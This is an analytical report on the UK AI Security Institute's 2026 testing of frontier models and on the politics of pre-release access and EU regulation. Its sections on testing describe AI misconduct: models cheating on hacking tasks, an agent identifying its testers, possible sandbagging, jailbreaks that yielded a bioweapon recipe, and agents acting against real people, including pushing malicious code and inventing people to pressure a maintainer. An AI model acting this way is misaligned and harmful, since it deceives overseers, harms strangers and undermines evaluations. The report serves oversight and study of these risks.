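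AISI has good reason to keep quiet about a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, because a public report would help attackers find it. That reason is weaker after the fix, when AISI could report how long its team took to get past the safeguards before and after it, without describing the method.

AISI's testing can be very quick. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The EU's Code of Practice describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Four days may be long enough to measure hacking skill, since a computer can make many attempts at once, but such a quick schedule leaves a company little time to fix anything difficult before launch.

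### What the hacking tests found

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The model must combine dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Shorter tests, in which a model searches for a hidden piece of data called a flag, check one skill at a time.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. One test was a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. It also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level short tasks. No model could complete any of these before April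 2025.

AISI repeated the test in May with a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to finish the institute's second range, Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges are small networks without defences, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A success therefore shows that a model can take over a badly protected company's network once it is in, but not that it could break into a well-run bank.

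AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many good security practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberately built route to a break-in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
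|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing for a successful attack. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

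With only 10 attempts, a model that succeeds 3 times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, although the first success on Cooling Tower suggests real improvement. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 very probably has a true rate above 70 per cent on that network, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there.

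AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results don't show what an OpenAI customer could do. They support OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. But OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model. AISI's confirmation is useful to outsiders, but there is no sign that the tests changed OpenAI's judgement.

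### Models that anyone can download

AISI doesn't need a company's permission to test an open model. It tested the hacking skills of two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported that they performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

This limits how much AISI can achieve by helping American companies improve their safeguards. If the gap stays at about six months, a filter on a closed model delays criminals by roughly that long. They can then download a similar model and remove any safeguards it has. Defenders can still use the delay to patch their systems.

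AISI has also studied whether developers can make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 it reported that this worked well for open protein models but might not survive further training by someone who wanted to restore the missing ability. This research could inform how developers train their models, though developers are not required to act on it.

### Why a test score can mislead

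Cheating can make a model's test score overstate its ability. In July 2026 AISI reported results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, each run 475 times on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five took shortcuts that the rules forbade or that went outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, less than half of their answers described it as wrong.

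A model that looks up the answer to a hacking puzzle hasn't shown that it can hack, so testers have to read records of what it did as well as count successes. These records are long, so AISI has built software to help people review them.

Scores can also be too low, because a model often does better when it can use more computing power on a task. AISI has warned that lower-budget tests may understate cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A criminal group or a foreign government might spend far more on a single valuable target than a tester spends on one run, so a low score on a small budget is weak evidence that a model is safe.

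Another problem with testing how a model behaves is that the model may realise who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate it from other systems. The agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it. A model that behaves well in such a test may do so only because it has noticed that it is being watched. Tests of hacking skill are less vulnerable to this because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, but it could still deliberately do badly. AISI has been trying out ways to catch models that do this.

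### Getting past the safeguards

AISI's red team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, according to The Star. In a session The New York Times described in 2026, an unnamed chatbot first refused to help with a biological weapon but eventually gave the team a detailed recipe. The team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

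According to earlier figures in the business magazine Raconteur, AISI had evaluated 22 unnamed models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them carry out illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and AISI recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about one for every 29 attempts, and an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts needs only one to succeed.

Every model's safeguards can eventually be broken, so it is more useful to know how much time and skill that takes. Safeguards that hold for six hours against full-time specialists will stop most casual users but may not stop a determined group, particularly if one member finds a method that works for almost any question and shares it. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced such methods even against the best-defended systems.

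### Whether companies fixed what AISI found

Companies appear to fix some of the weaknesses that AISI shows them, but most of the evidence comes from the people involved. Davies, on the government's side, told The New York Times in an article that The Star reprinted that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's annual report, which says AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. That count doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed or how serious they were.

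The companies' statements are similarly general. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It bases this partly on a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", and says it also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. AISI may well have been one of the external testers, since it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But OpenAI doesn't link any particular fix to AISI in that statement.

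Outsiders could verify a fix by comparing published results for the same attack from before and after the developer's changes. AISI and developers could release these figures without helping attackers. Until they do so regularly, the public has to take their word for how much the tests improve safeguards.

Companies' statements that they fixed the weaknesses AISI found are somewhat credible. A company has little reason to invite AISI in, give it a model without safeguards and then ignore what it finds, since a known and unrepaired weakness could embarrass the company later. AISI has therefore probably constrained companies' release procedures, by getting them to fix weaknesses that they would otherwise have left in place at launch. How much credit it deserves is harder to judge, because OpenAI and its competitors also employ their own red teams and private testers, who might have found the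 same weaknesses.

There is much less evidence that AISI affects whether or when a model is released. The publications listed on AISI's website up to late October 2026 include no announcement that it had stopped or delayed a launch. A delay could still have gone unreported, because a company that spent an extra week fixing a problem would have no duty to tell anyone.

Two cases suggest that AISI's findings do not determine whether developers release their models. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and AISI found several ways around its safeguards, according to Raconteur. Anthropic still released the model, though it may have fixed some of the weaknesses first. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but it cited its own fears about hacking and announced the restriction six days before AISI published its findings. Those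 findings independently supported Anthropic's fears, which probably mattered more to banks and governments judging the risk than to Anthropic.

### The agents that acted against real people

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge, using seven models and two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

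Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their combined runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

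AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of its first security alert, on 28 July, but the agents' behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it from unusual outgoing traffic. Nobody was using a system designed to watch the agents as they worked.

OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face break-in had escaped, but AISI had given these agents open internet access on purpose, because a real attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had accepted this risk with earlier and weaker models and, in its words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction.

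A mistake in the instructions made things worse by leading agents in some runs to believe wrongly that they could finish only by going beyond the task. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. In October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, in which it treated the model's failure to respect its limits as a separate cause.

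AISI presented the incident partly as a success, since its job is to find such behaviour in "a controlled evaluation" before more capable models are widely available. It deserves credit for publishing an unflattering account within a week. But an evaluation in which agents could approach strangers for three days wasn't well controlled, and those strangers had not agreed to take part.

### The pause, the restart and what testing can't settle

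AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing:

- tighter controls on agents' internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test;
- monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its limits;
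- a review of how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, while AISI's riskiest tests were still on hold. AISI examined the model before release, but presumably without some of its most realistic hacking tests. AISI has no power to delay a launch, so it couldn't make OpenAI wait until its testing facilities were repaired.

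The new controls also make the tests less realistic. An agent with limited internet access can't use everything an attacker could, so AISI may now underestimate some models. Simulations partly solve this problem without putting strangers at risk. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of the same general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But a model may act differently if it suspects that the people it is deceiving don't exist.

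Even for the original incident, AISI could not say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and its early analysis gave a mixed picture. It also couldn't estimate how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in about a fifth of its runs, but these were runs of a single very hard challenge, with filters off and sometimes with faulty instructions. A business using the model to write code should not expect anything like that rate. A developer deciding on release would want to know the rate in ordinary use, but a few dozen laboratory runs can't establish it.

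Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's behaviour itself and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's second report. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing after both AISI and Irregular, a private testing firm, reported that OpenAI's models had exceeded their limits. This promised change in procedure clearly follows from AISI's work, but it concerns how OpenAI manages its testers, and AISI's own lapse was part of the reason for it.

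## What happens when a developer declines UK testing

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Four weeks earlier, AISI had disclosed that the previous version, Mythos 5, had acted against real people during AISI's tests. AISI can ask for access to a model but has no legal power to compel it.

### What Anthropic withheld

As in June, Anthropic launched one model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, which allows more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

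About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 but had declined to submit it to AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, has acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

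Reports differ on how unusual this was. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Next Web, reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI until after launch. ITPro says only that this was a first for Anthropic. The narrower claim is safer, because AISI doesn't publish all its tests and outsiders can't check who else has refused.

*Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave no reason at the time and did not link the decision to AISI's findings about Mythos 5. In October Anthropic published its own investigation of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day as AISI's second report, which suggests that the two were still cooperating. Events in Washington explain the decision better than retaliation does.

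### The White House request

On 24 September Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

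The request is therefore well supported, but its role in the Mythos 5.1 decision is less certain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That timing is hard to reconcile with the model's launch on 1 September. Either the request came earlier or Anthropic acted before receiving it.

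Anthropic's launch announcement is better evidence. It said that only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1 and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others, including partners abroad. So the US government already had some influence over who abroad got the model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government had to approve the partner lists for both companies' restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary. Whether or not approval was required, the June export controls had given Anthropic good reason to consult officials first.

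The senior official also told Politico that US policy had been to review models first "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is consistent with that policy if American officials tested Astra first and OpenAI left AISI time to test it before release.

A rule about who tests first can still shut AISI out by accident, even if nobody refuses it access. Suppose Corvane finishes Petrel on 1 May and plans to launch it on 5 June. If American officials take 30 days, AISI gets the last five. If they also start a week late, AISI gets no time unless Corvane postpones the launch.

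### Whether testing resumed

More models came out while the request was in force. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Kelly counts Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but neither company had confirmed this.

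On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government confirmed the change the next day. At first, then, only British ministers had confirmed the reversal on the record, and they had an interest in announcing a success.

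OpenAI's conduct since then supports them. In November it gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so access had resumed in practice for at least one of the two companies. It is unconfirmed whether AISI has done pre-release testing on a new Anthropic model since the reversal.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tested by AISI before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
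| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes |

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But he also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

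### Why companies had cooperated

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, several AI companies committed to letting governments evaluate their models, according to the trade association techUK (2024). They also had practical reasons to keep that promise.

AISI finds flaws at little cost to the developer and has knowledge that a company can't easily buy. It has argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. For example, a private tester can check whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but a government tester may also know at which step groups that tried to make one have failed.

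Testing is also good for a company's reputation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it said that the US government, AISI and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). A cautious customer, such as a bank, would probably find outside testing more persuasive than the company's own assurances.

Cooperation also gives a developer regular contact with officials who advise ministers. The AI Security Institute has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Companies may also have hoped to avoid a law, since ministers have less reason to require what companies already do voluntarily. This last motive is an inference from the companies' interests, but if it mattered, it would have weakened as time passed without the promised British law.

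The US government can offer an American developer most of the same benefits through CAISI. It can also threaten much more than Britain can, as it showed in June. So when the White House asked for something that conflicted with British testing, a developer had little to gain by resisting.

### What ministers can do without a law

In the government's first public response, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic". Narayan was blunter in a speech on 12 October, telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). Developers face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

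Ministers could make more use of publicity. The public learned of the Mythos 5.1 exclusion from a newspaper. If AISI published a list of major new models, showing which ones it had tested before release, a company that refused testing would lose some of the reputation that testing now gives it. AISI would have to note whether a government had asked the company to refuse, or readers would blame companies for decisions made in Washington.

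AISI can also test any model on general sale. Fable 5.1 was the same model as Mythos 5.1, so AISI could have attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards as a customer. But those tests would have come after the launch and would have shown little of what Mythos 5.1 could do with fewer restrictions.

Negotiation seems to have worked in October. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan himself credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Britain also had expertise to offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so American officials would lose a skilled second opinion by shutting AISI out.

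But when Britain negotiates for access, the other side can demand more in return. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech. He doesn't speak for the US government, but a White House that controls access to models could make a similar demand.

### The law promised in 2024

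The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month set out its intention to legislate. In January 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* still referred to a "forthcoming UK frontier AI regulation Bill". In October 2026 the government was still speaking of legislation in general terms.

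On 22 September 2026, two days before Politico published its story, Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. Such standards could eventually bind more developers than a British law would. But the United States belongs to the G20, and Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so an agreement with compulsory testing looks unlikely soon.

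Three weeks later, Narayan said in a speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to the government's transcript (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Butcher, citing the Telegraph, describes one specific change the government had in mind. Planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. If criminals used Petrel to attack a British power station, the station's operator would have to report it. The amendments, as reported, would not make Corvane submit Petrel for testing.

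That same afternoon AISI published its paper on technical best practice, in which it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the paper as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. AISI doesn't make the law, and ministers could still propose one, but its statement suggests that compulsory testing was not imminent.

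Narayan opened the speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. He said earlier laws had done little for children in the mills because the state lacked the capability to enforce them, and concluded that expert institutions matter as much as laws. This is a good argument for funding AISI, but it doesn't justify leaving it without powers. Parliament gave the inspectors a right to enter mills, whereas AISI has the expertise but needs a developer's permission for access.

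### Consent or compulsion

The argument for voluntary testing is that it gives testers deeper access. A developer that wants help can hand over a model with its filters switched off, lend its engineers to explain odd results and talk openly about weaknesses. A developer compelled by law would have reason to supply only what the statute required. The record gives this argument some support. AISI has tested dozens of models with developers' consent, while the European Commission, whose compulsory power began only in August 2026, had announced no evaluation by early December.

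The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. A company may well hesitate to share its worst test results with a regulator that could fine it for them.

Critics reply that trust didn't get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride, who works on AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". McBride argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may come to see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

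Dependence on consent could also affect AISI's judgement, because needing a developer's permission for future tests gives it a reason to soften its findings. There is no sign that AISI has done so, and its August report on Mythos 5 was frank. But the temptation will grow if developers refuse testing more often.

A law would be harder to apply than Newton-Rex's remark suggests. Britain's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to its market. Narayan says that the government got its way over AI-made intimate images against "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk, whose platform has British users. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could close this gap by applying the duty to the underlying model, which Mythos shares with Fable 5.1. Fable was on sale worldwide,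 so Anthropic would have had to let AISI test the shared model with the safeguards off or keep Fable out of Britain. It might have chosen to keep Fable out, and British customers would then have lost access to it.

American law would also limit the effect of a British statute. A legal duty in Britain would give a company good reason to refuse a White House request to wait. But if the Commerce Department required an export licence, as it did in June, the company would face criminal penalties in the US for giving AISI's foreign staff the model without one, and it would almost certainly obey the US rule.

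These difficulties are reasons to keep the law narrow. The Tony Blair Institute itself wants a frontier AI bill that leaves technical details such as thresholds and model access for later and keeps AISI separate from the regulator. Parliament could require access before release, let AISI do the testing and give another body the power to fine a developer that refused. Companies might still worry that AISI would pass its findings to that body, so the law would have to specify what AISI could share. If such a law had been in force in September, Anthropic would have had to weigh a legal obligation against the White House's request.

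## Whether regulation has delayed the release of models

European regulation has delayed or prevented the release of some frontier models in Europe, mostly through data protection law and little, if at all, through the AI Act. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in June 2026. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026.

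### What the study counted

The researchers compared each model's release in the EU and the UK with its release in the US. They counted a model if it was released later than in the US or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to a model while it ranked as the world's best | 71 days (Claude 3 Opus, web app only) | None |

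GovAI found 68 cases. It seems to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places, because 11 per cent of 375 (about 41) and 7 per cent (about 26) add up to nearly 68. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 cases, or 82 per cent, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, which leaves three in neither group.

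Meta raises the average considerably. If, for illustration, it made a quarter of the 375 releases, it would account for about 24 of the roughly 41 EU cases, and the combined rate for the other three companies would be about 6 per cent.

Delays also became rarer, and no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 was delayed. GovAI suggests this is because the companies had built up compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had by then explained how data protection law applies to language models.

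### Late releases and lost time

The EU figure of 11 per cent counts all models equally, including many that few people would miss, so it doesn't measure how long Europeans went without the best AI. Suppose Corvane releases ten models in a year and keeps one small one out of the EU. Its rate is 10 per cent, but European customers lose little because they can use Petrel, its best model. If Corvane instead releases the small models on time and holds Petrel back for eight months, the rate is still 10 per cent, but European customers lose much more.

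GovAI therefore also checked access to whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The UK never had to wait for the top model. The EU waited 71 days in 2024 for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. That is about 2.4 per cent of the eight years in the study, or 5 to 6 per cent of the time since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The second figure is a fairer comparison because hardly anyone used chatbots before that launch.

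Even those 71 days overstate the EU's loss of access, because Anthropic opened its API, the service that lets other companies build on a model, in the EU and the US at the same time. A German software firm could therefore build Claude 3 Opus into its own product before its employees could use Anthropic's website.

But looking only at the top model misses other kinds of loss. A hospital that wants to run an image-reading model on its own computers needs one it can download. If Meta withholds such a model from the EU, access to a better chatbot on somebody else's servers may not replace it.

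### Why data protection law was the main cause

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. The text used to train language models mentions so many people that developers can't ask each of them for consent. Developers can argue that they have a "legitimate interest" in using the data, but they must then weigh that interest against people's rights, and a regulator may weigh it differently. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 per cent for model developers under the AI Act.

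GovAI found that training on personal data caused the most difficulty, and that image, audio and live video models seemed to face greater barriers than text models. This makes sense, since a face or voice can identify someone even without a name.

Britain kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it. Language may explain a few of the extra EU cases, because a model that works only in English can be released in Britain before it is ready for countries such as Poland. Still, the comparison suggests that regulators could prevent some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening anyone's rights.

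In Meta's dispute in Ireland, an objection led to a delay. The Irish Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In June 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta said that upgrades to its Llama AI products would not be possible in Europe for the time being, and explicitly linked the delay to GDPR compliance and the Irish regulator's scrutiny.

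Meta went further the next month. Axios' *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU* reports that Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio or video as well as text, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It planned to withhold later multimodal models there too. According to SpaceWar, Meta said the problem was how to comply with the GDPR.

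Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU in spring 2025, 18 months after the US, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. The June 2024 objection can't explain the whole 18-month gap, because Meta launched its assistant in the US in September 2023, nine months before the dispute became public. Meta may have expected trouble, or it may have just started with its home market.

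The same company had a quicker dispute in Brazil, whose data protection law closely follows the GDPR. After the Irish intervention, the Brazilian regulator suspended a change to Meta's privacy policy that would have let the company train its AI on Brazilian users' data. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes three objections:

- Meta's legal basis for using the data was doubtful, especially for sensitive data;
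- it had not told users clearly about the change;
- users found it hard to exercise their right to opt out.

In its technical report, the regulator also noted that Meta treated Brazilian users differently from European ones, although Brazil's law was similar to Europe's. Meta negotiated, made changes over several rounds, and got the suspension lifted. It launched Meta AI in Brazil in October 2024, while the regulator was still inspecting the feature.

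The sequence is clear in Brazil, which GovAI's study does not cover. A regulator made specific objections, the company changed what it was doing, and the product came out a few months later. A count of delays would record the wait but not the changes users got in return. TechRepublic cites a similar argument from BEUC, a European consumer organisation, and noyb, a privacy group, which say developers should build products that protect users' safety and privacy. This is a good response to the view that delays only do harm. It is less convincing where a regulator takes a year to say what it wants, since waiting alone gives users no extra protection.

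Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI development when the study came out. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and Markeviciute warns that a rigid outcome could create new delays.

### The AI Act before enforcement

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model in its dataset, although the press has often blamed the Act for missing products.

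When ChatGPT's new voice feature was missing from the EU in autumn 2024, press reports linked its absence to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. But Taylor Wessing notes that the ban covers only workplaces and education, so its connection with a general voice assistant was unclear. The ban did not require the delay, since it began to apply more than three months after OpenAI announced the EU launch on 22 October 2024, but worry about the ban may have contributed.

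The absence of AI Act delays is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. Developers could launch a model before completing the required paperwork, so the duties were unlikely to delay releases. Some developers apparently did this. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) identifies 20 models that its researchers think lacked the required public summary of training data in the first week of enforcement, excluding older models with a 2027 deadline. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the study's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

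The ten months still provide some evidence that writing a safety framework and testing a model to the Code of Practice's standard did not take much longer than companies' usual preparations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the whole Code, and none of their public releases between January and May 2026 came late to the EU. If the work had taken much longer, at least one of them might have launched in America first and finished the European work afterwards.

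But comparing Europe with America can't detect a delay that affects both. Suppose a company spends an extra 20 business days testing a model because of the Code, then launches it in every market on the same day. The AI Act would have delayed the release by about a month, but GovAI's method would record no delay. Such a delay is more likely under the AI Act than under data protection law, because a company usually tests a model once for all its markets.

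### How reliable the causes are

GovAI had to infer causes from public sources, and companies have reasons to blame regulation. Doing so is less embarrassing than admitting that a product isn't ready or that there aren't enough chips to run it, and it can help with lobbying. In *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025), Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative said that companies were delaying AI products in Europe because of uncertainty about fines, but that they might also be "making a political point about overregulation".

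Misleading explanations from companies would make the figure of 56 too high. The figure could also be too low, since a company in confidential talks with a regulator may prefer not to mention them. Even if ten of the 56 cases had other causes, regulation would still be the main cause of 46 out of 68, or about two-thirds. In Meta's case, the regulators' interventions are on record, so the attribution doesn't depend entirely on the company's explanation.

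The choice of companies is a bigger limitation. GovAI left out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, among others. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an investigation into how X used European users' public posts to train its Grok models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI code delayed until August*. So data protection pressure reached beyond the four companies in the study, but an investigation doesn't necessarily delay a release, and the study can't show how often that happened at the companies it left out.

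The count also covers only language models. Burke reports that OpenAI's video generator Sora, launched in late 2024, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, but it would presumably be excluded. Since GovAI found greater barriers for models that handle images and sound, including more such products might well have raised the European rates.

### Missing products since August 2026

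None of the known EU delays since enforcement began involved the AI Act holding back a frontier model. The evidence for these months comes from individual cases rather than a systematic count like GovAI's, so it could miss short or unannounced delays.

The best-documented case, Apple's new assistant Siri AI, concerns a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes large platforms give competitors equal access. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced in June that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple blamed EU regulators' interpretation of the DMA, which it said would force it to let any virtual assistant read users' private data and control their other apps without adequate protection. Apple had proposed an intermediary program that would give rival assistants safer access, and wanted 18 months to introduce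 it while Siri AI was already available.

The Commission rejected both the plan and Apple's account of it. Its spokesman, Regnier, said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA forbids new products (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. The Commission later disputed Apple's account again on a question-and-answer page (Lefebvre, *Siri AI en Europe*, 2026).

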